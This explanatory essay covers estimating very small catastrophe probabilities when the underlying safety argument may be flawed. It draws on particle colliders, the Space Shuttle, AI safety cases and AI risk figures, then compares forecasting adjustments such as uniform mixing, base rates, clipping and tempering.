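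People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives may depend on it. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to be more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

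An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

With 99.9% confidence in the theory and 99% in each of the model and the calculation, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 2%. Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each kind of flaw. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones, a mistake that checking the calculation would have caught. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out lithium-7's contribution. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it, so checking his arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate.

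These error rates can't go straight into the formula, because most errors are harmless. If "flawed" covers every rounding error, P(not A) may be 10%, but P(X|not A) is then small. Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion makes P(X|not A) larger and P(not A) smaller. Combining P(not A) from the broad definition with P(X|not A) from the narrow one exaggerates the danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses error rates from other scientific work to suggest a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider is wrong, and this chance makes up most of its upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid, but the risk would reach it only if disaster were certain whenever the assessment was wrong.

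AI developers face the same problem when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. This part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), which Barrett and colleagues suspect would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future. Even 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the argument fails, so it could support a risk estimate of one in a million only if the risk, should the argument fail, were no more than one in 50,000.

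### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Critics feared that collisions might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The main argument for safety is that the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of cosmic ray collisions at similar or higher energies.

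For the American collider, an influential analysis used cosmic rays to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the calculated limit.

The safety case had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The oversight supports the premise that experts overlook flaws even when the stakes are very high. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

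The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail. Several theories imply that black holes this small would evaporate immediately. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and, if dangerous, already destroyed it. If they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

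Layers like these can greatly reduce the chance of failure. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all of them, such as a shared misunderstanding of gravity, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers might support a claim with several diverse arguments, but the same limit would apply if all of them relied on one set of tests.

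Ord and colleagues then asked how safe the collider would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

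The calculation shows that the safety report alone could not establish that the risk was acceptable. Nobody had good evidence about P(X|not A), so the calculation does not show that the risk was unacceptable either. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been a thousand times their limit.

### The Space Shuttle

Rockets fail often enough to provide a better test. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected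 to lose only one.

The available record supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature rockets, that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

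He also described how people can mistake a model failure for a safety margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of the rubber seals in a booster rocket to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. The formula that predicted the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value.

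The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*. NASA's *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts* recounts that two of them ended in disaster: Challenger during launch and Columbia during re-entry in February 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been correct throughout, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. With management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in 1.1 million.

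Sources disagree on what NASA's official estimate was. The agency's director of shuttle operations later put it at 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Even at that rate, the probability of two or more losses would have been only about 1 in 11,000.

The decomposition would have helped before the first launch. Suppose somebody was 90% sure of management's figure and otherwise trusted the engineers. The estimated risk per flight would have been

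0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. That is still ten times lower than the engineers' figure, but it is a hundred times higher than management's. The shuttles then completed 24 flights without a loss, which would have raised confidence in management's figure only from 90% to 92%, because the engineers' figure also made such a record likely. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight would have cut it to about 1%.

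Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarizes a retrospective NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell only after the accidents had revealed its main causes. These figures also come from a model, built with 30 years of hindsight. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. There was one, but if the figures are right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%.

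NASA had given up numerical risk analysis because an earlier analysis was too pessimistic, and this helped produce a later risk estimate that was much too low. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, reports that a study during the Apollo programme gave a Moon landing less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm and ended the practice. Apollo then succeeded without losing anyone in space, which seemed to show that the agency could manage without the analysis.

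### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The difference between P(X|A) and P(X) is also known as the difference between confidence inside an argument and confidence outside it. Inside confidence is what the argument gives if everything in it is right, and outside confidence also allows for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a polling model gives an incumbent all but one chance in a billion of winning an election. If there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and the race would look even without it, the incumbent has about a 0.5% chance of losing. (Uniform mixing is the special case that sets P(X|not A) to 1/2 for every yes-or-no question.)

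This distinction provides a reply to people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. A number that low requires near-certainty about every way the catastrophe might happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that companies will hand critical infrastructure over to AI systems with little oversight, and a 1% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe. That route alone has a probability of one in 10,000. Anyone who says one in a million needs grounds for thinking that these numbers are much too high, and needs similar grounds for every other route.

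Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, proposes a test for claims of extreme confidence. Someone who is 99.99% confident of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He doubts that anybody could do this, even with statements like "53 is a prime number", if each statement needed its own line of reasoning. At 99.9999% confidence, the test requires a million statements, which would take about a year to say aloud.

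*Advancing Certainty* (2010) takes the opposite side, arguing that the image of a year of talking is misleading because it makes people think of fatigue instead of evidence. It suggests imagining a computer that contains one's model of the world and calculates thousands of probabilities in seconds. On this view, strong evidence should produce extreme probabilities, and doubting them also requires a reason. The essay considers "science has been wrong before" a poor reason, because scientists can find out why Kelvin was wrong and avoid his mistake.

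As the essay says, doubt needs reasons, and a record of failures among similar arguments is one. Learning from Kelvin's mistake removes one source of error and so reduces P(not A), but it doesn't remove errors that depend on something nobody has discovered yet, which is the kind Kelvin made. A computer doesn't help either if its model is wrong, because it will quickly produce thousands of wrong probabilities.

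A better point comes up in the discussion below the essay. Physicists can calculate the chance that the molecules in a marble statue will all happen to move the same way, so that it waves its hand. The result is absurdly small. Experiments show that people are often wrong when they claim to be 99% sure, but it would be silly to raise the statue's chance of waving to 1% for that reason. The physicists may well have made a mistake, but even then the statue would almost certainly stay still.

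### How much risk a failed argument leaves

A failed argument can still have a true conclusion, so when an argument fails, we go back to what we would have believed without it. For example, in a lottery with 100 million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning. Someone who calculates this may have misunderstood the draw, which might even be rigged. But without a reason to think the draw favours a particular ticket, that ticket's chance is still one in 100 million, because the chances of all the tickets must add up to 1.

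The effect of the same kind of doubt therefore varies enormously:

| Case | Calculated probability | Chance that the argument fails | Probability if it fails | Combined probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord and colleagues' example | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Incumbent loses the election | 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 50% | About 0.5% |
| Loss of a shuttle, per flight | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
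| A given lottery ticket wins | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

For the Shuttle, the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights indicated what to expect if management's reasoning was wrong. The colliders had no such record. Ord and colleagues argue that because we don't know P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, we shouldn't assume it is tiny. A critic could answer that the current theory of black holes may be wrong in countless ways, very few of which would make the collider dangerous. The black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly, yet leave the old stars intact. The general chance that physics is wrong would therefore be little reason to expect this particular disaster. That reply seems good, but it is also an argument, and somebody would have to estimate how likely it is to fail.

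The risk from AI is harder to estimate. In the 2026 expert panel, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 even if AI progress is slow. Suppose a sceptic's argument implies a chance of one in a million, but the sceptic allows a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the panel's figure is right. The combined estimate is then about 81 in a million. The sceptic can reject this by arguing that the panel's figure is also far too high, and that the risk would be tiny even if the first argument failed. The two sides may therefore agree about how often arguments fail and still differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of the risk.

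### Objections to a general floor

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, argues that the mere possibility of a flawed model does not justify a rule against giving any debatable claim a probability below, say, one in a million. One problem with such a rule is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1. If each of the 100 million tickets in a lottery with one winner had a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of winners would be 100.

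A floor on probabilities can also lead someone who knows very little to a confident conclusion. Karnofsky imagines a claim that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ future lives. A donor who is too unsure to give the claim a probability below one in a million must count the donation as saving at least 10⁴⁴ lives on average, which makes it better than almost anything else the donor could do. Anybody could exploit this rule by making a large enough claim.

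Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry about their own argument. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the argument might seem to forbid everything. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. A decision should therefore depend on how much an action changes the probability of catastrophe, and a floor applied equally to both options doesn't affect that difference.

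They also apply the argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the example with a calculated risk of one in a billion and a corrected risk of one in a million, the estimate would be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still a hundred times the calculated figure. This makes their method hard to dismiss, but the calculation assumes the corrected figure of one in a million. It does not help anyone who thinks that P(X|not A) is tiny.

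Karnofsky prefers to adjust the expected value of an action rather than the probability of an event. He imagines several models of how much good the action will do, and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. If the models' estimates are normally distributed, a standard way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its standard deviation. Suppose a speculative model predicts that a project will save 1,000 lives, with a standard deviation of 1,000, while experience with similar projects suggests one life, with a standard deviation of one. The combined estimate is 1.001 lives, so the speculative model has almost no effect.

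This makes sense if both models are rough measurements of the same quantity, but it works badly if one is right and the other wrong. If the speculative model has a 10% chance of being right, the project would save about 101 lives on average. Ord and colleagues' formula takes this kind of average, so it preserves a small chance of a very large harm, which Karnofsky's weighting would almost eliminate.

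## Mixing an estimate with a uniform distribution

To allow for a failed argument, a forecaster needs to say how large the risk would be without it, and often nobody knows. Uniform mixing uses a crude answer: if the estimate is wrong, every possible outcome is equally likely. The forecaster gives this uniform distribution a small weight ε and keeps the rest of the weight on her own estimate. If she gave an outcome the probability p and there are K possible outcomes, its new probability is

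m = (1 − ε)p + ε/K

With ε = 1%, an estimate of 10% on a yes-or-no question becomes 10.4%, and an estimate of zero becomes 0.5%.

### What mixing guarantees

Mixing limits the log penalty for a confident error, and it costs little if the original forecast was right. Both results follow directly from the formula. Since (1 − ε)p can't be negative, m is at least ε/K, so the log penalty is at most

−ln(ε/K) = ln(K/ε)

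Since ε/K can't be negative either, m is at least (1 − ε)p, so

−ln m ≤ −ln p − ln(1 − ε)

The mixed forecast's log loss therefore exceeds the original's by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.01005 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). The bound holds for every outcome, and so for the average over any set of questions, however the forecaster arrived at her estimates.

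Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, prove the same two limits for forecasts of a quantity between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution has a density of 1 on that interval, so the mixed forecast's expected log loss is at most −ln ε, and at most the original loss plus −ln(1 − ε). They note that changing the forecast and keeping the log score gives the same number as keeping the forecast and changing the score, but they prefer to change the forecast because the changed score is no longer proper.

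They also use mixing to justify a simpler score, which caps the log loss at −ln ε. For an ordinary probability p, the mixed loss is never above the capped loss and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below it, because the mixture ε + (1 − ε)p is at least as large as both ε and p, and at most twice the larger of them.

Theorists often rely on mixing because many proofs about learning fail if a single mistake can cost an unlimited amount. *Logistic Regression* (2018) uses both limits in a proof about forecasters who predict one case after another. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use them to explain why large language models do nearly as well on new text as on their training text. Their result also suggests how to choose ε. Suppose that each nat of worst-case loss matters as much as C nats of average loss. The quantity to minimize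 is then

−ln(1 − ε) + C ln(K/ε)

Its slope in ε is 1/(1 − ε) − C/ε, which is zero at ε = C/(1 + C). In their example, a model chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and C is about 1/9, so ε is 10%. Mixing then adds at most 0.105 nats to the loss per token, and the worst possible loss is ln(500,000), or 13.1 nats. This is only slightly less than the 13.8 nats lost when an event given one chance in a million happens. On a yes-or-no question, the same ε would limit the loss to 3.0 nats.

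Mixing can also slow learning from data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, November 2026) studies how to learn a single forecast that works well under many scoring rules. To include log loss, the paper mixes in a uniform distribution, whose weight must be smaller when the forecast has to be more accurate. A smaller weight lowers the floor on the probabilities, and log loss is very steep near a low floor, so small errors in the learned probabilities matter more. For questions with two or three outcomes, the paper's guarantee requires roughly 10,000 times as many examples to cut the permitted error by a factor of ten, compared with about 100 times as many for smoother scoring rules.

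### One in a million becomes 0.5%

Suppose a forecaster gives an event one chance in a million and then mixes with ε = 1%. The new probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.005, or just over 0.5%. If the event happens, her log penalty is 5.3 nats instead of 13.8. If it doesn't, her penalty is 0.005 nats instead of almost nothing. She gains about 8.5 nats in the rare case and loses 0.005 in the common one. If q is the true probability, the two balance when

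q × 8.517 = (1 − q) × 0.00501

which gives a q of about 1 in 1,700. Mixing improves her expected log score only if the events she calls one in a million really happen more often than that.

| True probability | Excess log loss of "1 in 1,000,000" | Excess log loss after mixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 |
| 1 in 1,700 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0024 |
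| 1 in 100 | 0.0822 | 0.0019 |

A forecaster whose estimates are a hundred times too low would therefore do better to leave them unchanged than to mix with ε = 1%. The threshold is even higher under the Brier score, where mixing helps when the true probability is closer to m than to p, which here means above about 1 in 400.

A smaller ε lowers the bar but also weakens the protection. For small probabilities, the break-even point under the log score is approximately

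q ≈ (m − p)/ln(m/p)

With ε = 1 in 10,000, an estimate of one in a million becomes about 1 in 19,600, and mixing helps if the true probability is above about 1 in 79,000. The maximum penalty rises from 5.3 to 9.9 nats. Choosing ε therefore requires judging how overconfident the forecaster is.

Mixing would have worked well for the Space Shuttle. Across its 135 flights, two of which were lost, management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have had a total log penalty of 23.0 nats. Mixing with ε = 1% would have cut the penalty to 11.3, close to the 10.5 for the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. But this would have worked only because rockets fail about as often as the mixed forecast implied. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, the same adjustment would have produced an estimate 5,000 times too high.

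### Large differences between risks almost disappear

After mixing with ε = 1%, one in a million becomes 0.500099% and one in a billion becomes 0.5000001%. The first estimate was a thousand times the second, and is now still larger, but only by about 0.02%. Anyone who knows ε and K can recover the original estimate from the mixed estimate m as (m − ε/K)/(1 − ε). But that requires knowing m to many decimal places, and if a risk report rounds both numbers to 0.5%, its readers can't tell them apart.

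How much mixing matters depends on the decision. Suppose a developer is choosing between two safeguards, one that leaves a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and a more expensive one that leaves a one-in-a-billion risk. If the developer multiplies the reduction in probability by the harm, mixing makes almost no difference, because it only multiplies the gap between any two estimates by 1 − ε. But if company policy forbids any risk above 1 in 100,000, both safeguards pass before mixing and fail afterwards.

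### The result depends on how the outcomes are divided

A uniform distribution gives each outcome the same probability, so somebody has to decide what counts as one outcome. If the only question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, catastrophe gets a probability of 1/2. If the forecaster divides the future into 1,000 scenarios, one of which is a catastrophe, catastrophe gets 1/1,000. With ε = 1%, mixing adds 1 in 200 in the first case and 1 in 100,000 in the second. If the forecaster instead lists 999 kinds of catastrophe and one scenario without any, mixing adds almost 1 in 100.

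Forecasts of quantities have the same problem, because the result depends on the scale on which the distribution is uniform. Suppose a forecast covers how many people an AI accident will kill, from 1 person to 8 billion. If every number of deaths is equally likely, the chance of more than 800 million is 90%. If every tenfold range is equally likely, so that 10 to 100 deaths gets the same share as 100 to 1,000, the chance is about 10%. With a 1% weight on the uniform distribution, the first choice contributes 0.9 percentage points to the estimate and the second contributes about 0.1. For quantities with no upper or lower limit, Gressmann and colleagues first compress the number line into the interval from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on how they compress it.

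Earthquake forecasters use uniform mixing in practice, and their work shows that it has little effect when there are many outcomes. In *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, Kagan (2008) spreads 1% of the earthquakes expected in the western Pacific evenly over the whole region. He does this to prevent "surprises", meaning earthquakes in places where the data since 1977 show none nearby, and says he chose the figure ad hoc.

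In *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009) divided California and its surroundings into cells a tenth of a degree wide and tested their model on past earthquakes. Between 1989 and 1993, three earthquakes struck an area where the model's forecast was about 3 earthquakes per million cells in five years, compared with 130 under a uniform forecast. Mixing in 1% of the uniform forecast would have raised the model's figure from 3 to about 4.3, still about a thirtieth of the uniform forecast.

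Treating each outcome as its own yes-or-no question avoids tiny shares, but the probabilities then add up to more than 1, as they did with a floor under every lottery ticket. If a forecaster mixes the probability of each of the 100 cardinals in the conclave separately with 1/2, using ε = 1%, the total is

0.99 × 1 + 100 × 0.005 = 1.49

With 1,000 candidates it would be 5.99.

*Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) avoids this by sharing out one small probability. The paper simulates the number of earthquakes in each area 100,000 times, then divides a total probability of 1 in 100,001 evenly among all the numbers above the highest one simulated, up to a generous maximum. The total stays small however many numbers share it, but the more there are, the less protection each one gets.

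### Where in a chain of estimates to mix

When a risk model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the effect of mixing depends heavily on whether it comes before or after the multiplication. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with an estimated probability of 1%. Their product is 1 in 10 billion. Mixing every step with ε = 1% raises each one to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 1.49%, and the product becomes

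0.0149⁵ ≈ 7 in 10 billion

Mixing only the final product gives 0.5%, almost seven million times as much. If the attack happens, the log penalty is 21.0 nats in the first case and 5.3 nats in the second, down from 23.0 nats without mixing.

The two methods make different assumptions about the errors. Mixing each step treats the errors as independent, so a large underestimate would require several estimates to be wrong at once. Mixing the final product allows for the whole model to be wrong, perhaps because the attacker has found a route that skips all five steps. There are also possibilities in between. If there is a 1% chance that one shared mistake makes all five estimates worthless, and each step then has an independent 50% chance, the probability is about

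0.01 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03%

In risk models that ask simulated experts about one step at a time, a floor on each answer gives little protection against a mistake that all the answers share. A single language model simulating five experts may well make such a mistake.

### Mixing with a base rate

Many of these problems come from using 1/2 as the fallback. If there is a known base rate r for comparable events, the forecaster can use that instead:

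m = (1 − ε)p + εr

With r = 1 in 10,000 and ε = 1%, an estimate of 1 in a million becomes about 2 in a million, and an estimate of 1 in a billion becomes about 1 in a million, so the two still differ by a factor of two. How outcomes are divided also matters less, because a forecaster who splits an accident into two kinds also splits its base rate between them.

The protection is also much weaker. The largest possible penalty is now −ln(εr), which here is 13.8 nats. Mixing reduces the penalty by only 0.7 nats if the event happens, but increases it by almost nothing if the event doesn't happen, and it improves the expected score whenever the true probability is above about 1 in 700,000. To protect against a true probability of one in a thousand, the forecaster would need a much higher r or a much larger ε.

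Weather forecasters have used this method for years. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points, and if no run reaches 35 °C, counting runs puts the probability of such a hot day at zero. Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, replace each run with a small bell curve and blend the result with the climatology, the distribution of past weather at that place. They choose the climatology's weight and the other settings by how well the resulting forecasts perform. They tested their method on temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow Airport and the German island of Heligoland.

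Blending in the climatology can even make forecasts sharper. According to *Parameter Estimation Through Ignorance* (2012), it allows narrower curves around the model runs and "fewer bad busts", since the climatology covers the outcomes that the narrow curves miss. The paper adds that one model may beat another before blending and lose to it afterwards, so a fair comparison should blend both. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) uses the log score to choose the width of the curves and the weight of the climatology together. It notes that some blended forecasts may still be less sharp than the climatology alone.

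Choosing the weight this way requires a record that includes some surprises. Without them, the lowest forecasts score best, so the best-fitting ε is zero. A weather service has thousands of days of forecasts to fit, but for AI catastrophes the best-fitting ε would stay at zero, and so give no protection, until the first one occurred.

Mixing with a small ε protects against estimates that are far too low but does almost nothing about the overestimates that language models often make. It can multiply a tiny estimate by thousands, but it can't lower any estimate below 1 − ε times its original value. For the model whose forecasts of rare events in the simulated cities averaged 30%, mixing with the true average of 1.5% at ε = 1% gives 29.7%. Getting down to 5% would require an ε of 88%, which leaves the model's forecasts with a weight of only 12%. Mixing with 1/2 instead would raise the 30% slightly.

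### Base rates for events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, and mixing with zero offers no protection. The usual remedy is Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of an event that happened k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule is itself a form of uniform mixing, as rearranging it shows:

(k + 1)/(n + 2) = (1 − ε)(k/n) + ε/2, where ε = 2/(n + 2)

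The weight of the uniform distribution, ε, shrinks as the data accumulate, so nobody has to choose it by hand. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) uses the rule to estimate how often three statistics from a sports match all reach certain thresholds, based on as few as 20 games. If all three have never done so in the same game in 20 games, the estimate is 1 in 22, and ε is about 9%. The rule greatly improved the log loss of forecasts based on past frequencies. For OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks without a severity-4 flag, the rule would give an estimate of about 1 in 54,000.

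A common variant, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half an event instead of a whole one and estimates (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). For an event that has never happened, it gives about half of Laplace's figure. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses this variant as a fallback when too few of its statistical models give a valid forecast.

The choice of trials matters much more than the choice of rule. For the yearly base rate of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 6 if we count the four years since the release of ChatGPT, 1 in 72 if we count the 70 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, and about 1 in 10,000 if we count 10,000 years of human civilization. With ε = 1%, these rates would add about 1,700 in a million, 140 in a million and 1 in a million to the estimate. The longest record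 is the least relevant, since there was no AI for nearly all of it. The shortest is weak evidence because four years without a catastrophe would be likely even at a high yearly risk.

One compromise is to combine a narrow class of cases with a broad one. Tiwari and colleagues do something similar when they combine language models' forecasts with those of markets and crowds. They estimate the best weights separately for each source of questions, then pull these estimates toward the best weights for all questions together. A source with n resolved questions keeps n/(n + 50) of its own estimate, so at 50 questions the two count equally. The same rule could work for base rates. If ten launches of a new kind of AI system have gone well and 1 in 1,000 software launches in general ends badly, then

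r = (10/60) × 0 + (50/60) × 0.001 ≈ 1 in 1,200

But somebody still has to choose the broad class, and the number 50.

Other people's forecasts can also serve as the fallback. *Multiplicative Oracle Inequalities for Transductive Learning via Level-Set Aggregation* (2026) mixes each forecast with a uniform distribution if there are fewer outcomes than forecasts, and with the average of all the forecasts otherwise. With N forecasts, mixing in the average keeps the log penalty at most ln(N/ε) above that of the best forecast. Suppose nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says 1%. The average is about 1 in 1,000, and mixing it into one of the low estimates with a weight of ε = 1% gives about 11 in a million. This method works without any past events, but only if at least one expert took the risk seriously.

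When r is very uncertain, its highest plausible value tends to dominate its average. If r is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, its average is about 1 in 200. With ε = 1%, an estimate of one in a million then becomes about 51 in a million, compared with 2 in a million if r were known to be 1 in 10,000. The result therefore depends largely on r, which may be no easier to agree on than the original estimate.

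### Clipping

Clipping is a simpler way to avoid extreme forecasts. It raises every probability below a floor to that floor, and usually caps probabilities near 1 in the same way. The table compares a floor of 0.5% with the two kinds of mixing at ε = 1%.

| Original estimate | Mixed with 1/2 | Mixed with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | Clipped at 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 10% |
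| 1% | 1.49% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.099% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5001% | 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.5000% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

Clipping's main advantage over uniform mixing is that it leaves moderate forecasts unchanged. But it raises every estimate below the floor to the same value, which erases their ranking and makes the original values unrecoverable. It also removes the absolute difference between two risks below the floor, which mixing almost preserves. A developer comparing the two safeguards by their clipped estimates would see no reason to pay anything for the better one.

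The damage depends on how high the floor is. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combines forecasts from several AI systems and clips the result at 5% and 95% to keep the log score finite. Its main conclusions, drawn from 113 questions about events such as political announcements, were the same without clipping. A 5% floor would be useless for catastrophic risks, because the 2026 expert panel's medians of 0.08% and 1% would both become 5%. Tiwari and colleagues use a floor of one in a million, and only for calculations that involve logarithms. That floor preserves far more information but allows a penalty of up to 13.8 nats. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instead puts a floor of 1 in 1,000 inside the scoring rule, but *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper.

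Clipping can also protect a forecaster's score against mistakes in the record. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the record gets a share η of the outcomes wrong. If a forecaster knows the true probabilities but clips them at t and 1 − t, her average log loss is

1/2 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

This is smallest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). If 1% of the outcomes are wrong, the best floor is about 2%. The improvement is tiny, from 0.5100 to 0.5098 nats, partly because few of the true probabilities in this example are close to 0 or 1.

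Uniform mixing solves this particular problem exactly. An event with probability p goes into the record as a "yes" with probability

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η

which is uniform mixing with ε = 2η. But this is the probability that the record will say "yes", and a risk assessor needs the probability that the event will happen. Raising the estimate of a disaster because somebody might record it wrongly would improve the score and make the estimate worse.

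A smoother alternative is to learn the floor from past forecasts. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) tries this on Australian weather forecasts, noting that forecasters who minimize squared error may reasonably give very rare events a probability of zero. It adjusts the forecasts with logistic regression, which passes a weighted input through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. The input is the original forecast, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the output can't get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

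The revised forecasts had a bounded log loss and did about as well as before on the Brier score and on the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions when any forecast above 35% counts as a "yes". The last two measures aren't sensitive to very small probabilities, so the result shows that the protection does little harm to ordinary weather forecasts, but it doesn't show how much information about rare events the revision destroyed.

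## Tempering: pulling log-odds toward a centre

Mixing adds about the same amount to every small estimate, so very different risks end up looking alike. Tempering makes a larger correction the more extreme the estimate is. The forecaster converts her probability p into log-odds, divides them by a number T above 1 and converts the result back. Her new probability m satisfies

ln(m/(1 − m)) = (1/T) × ln(p/(1 − p))

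With T = 2, an estimate of 1% (log-odds of −4.6) becomes 9.1% (log-odds of −2.3). An estimate of 50% doesn't change because its log-odds are zero, and all other estimates move toward it. With T below 1, they move away from 50%, which is called extremizing.

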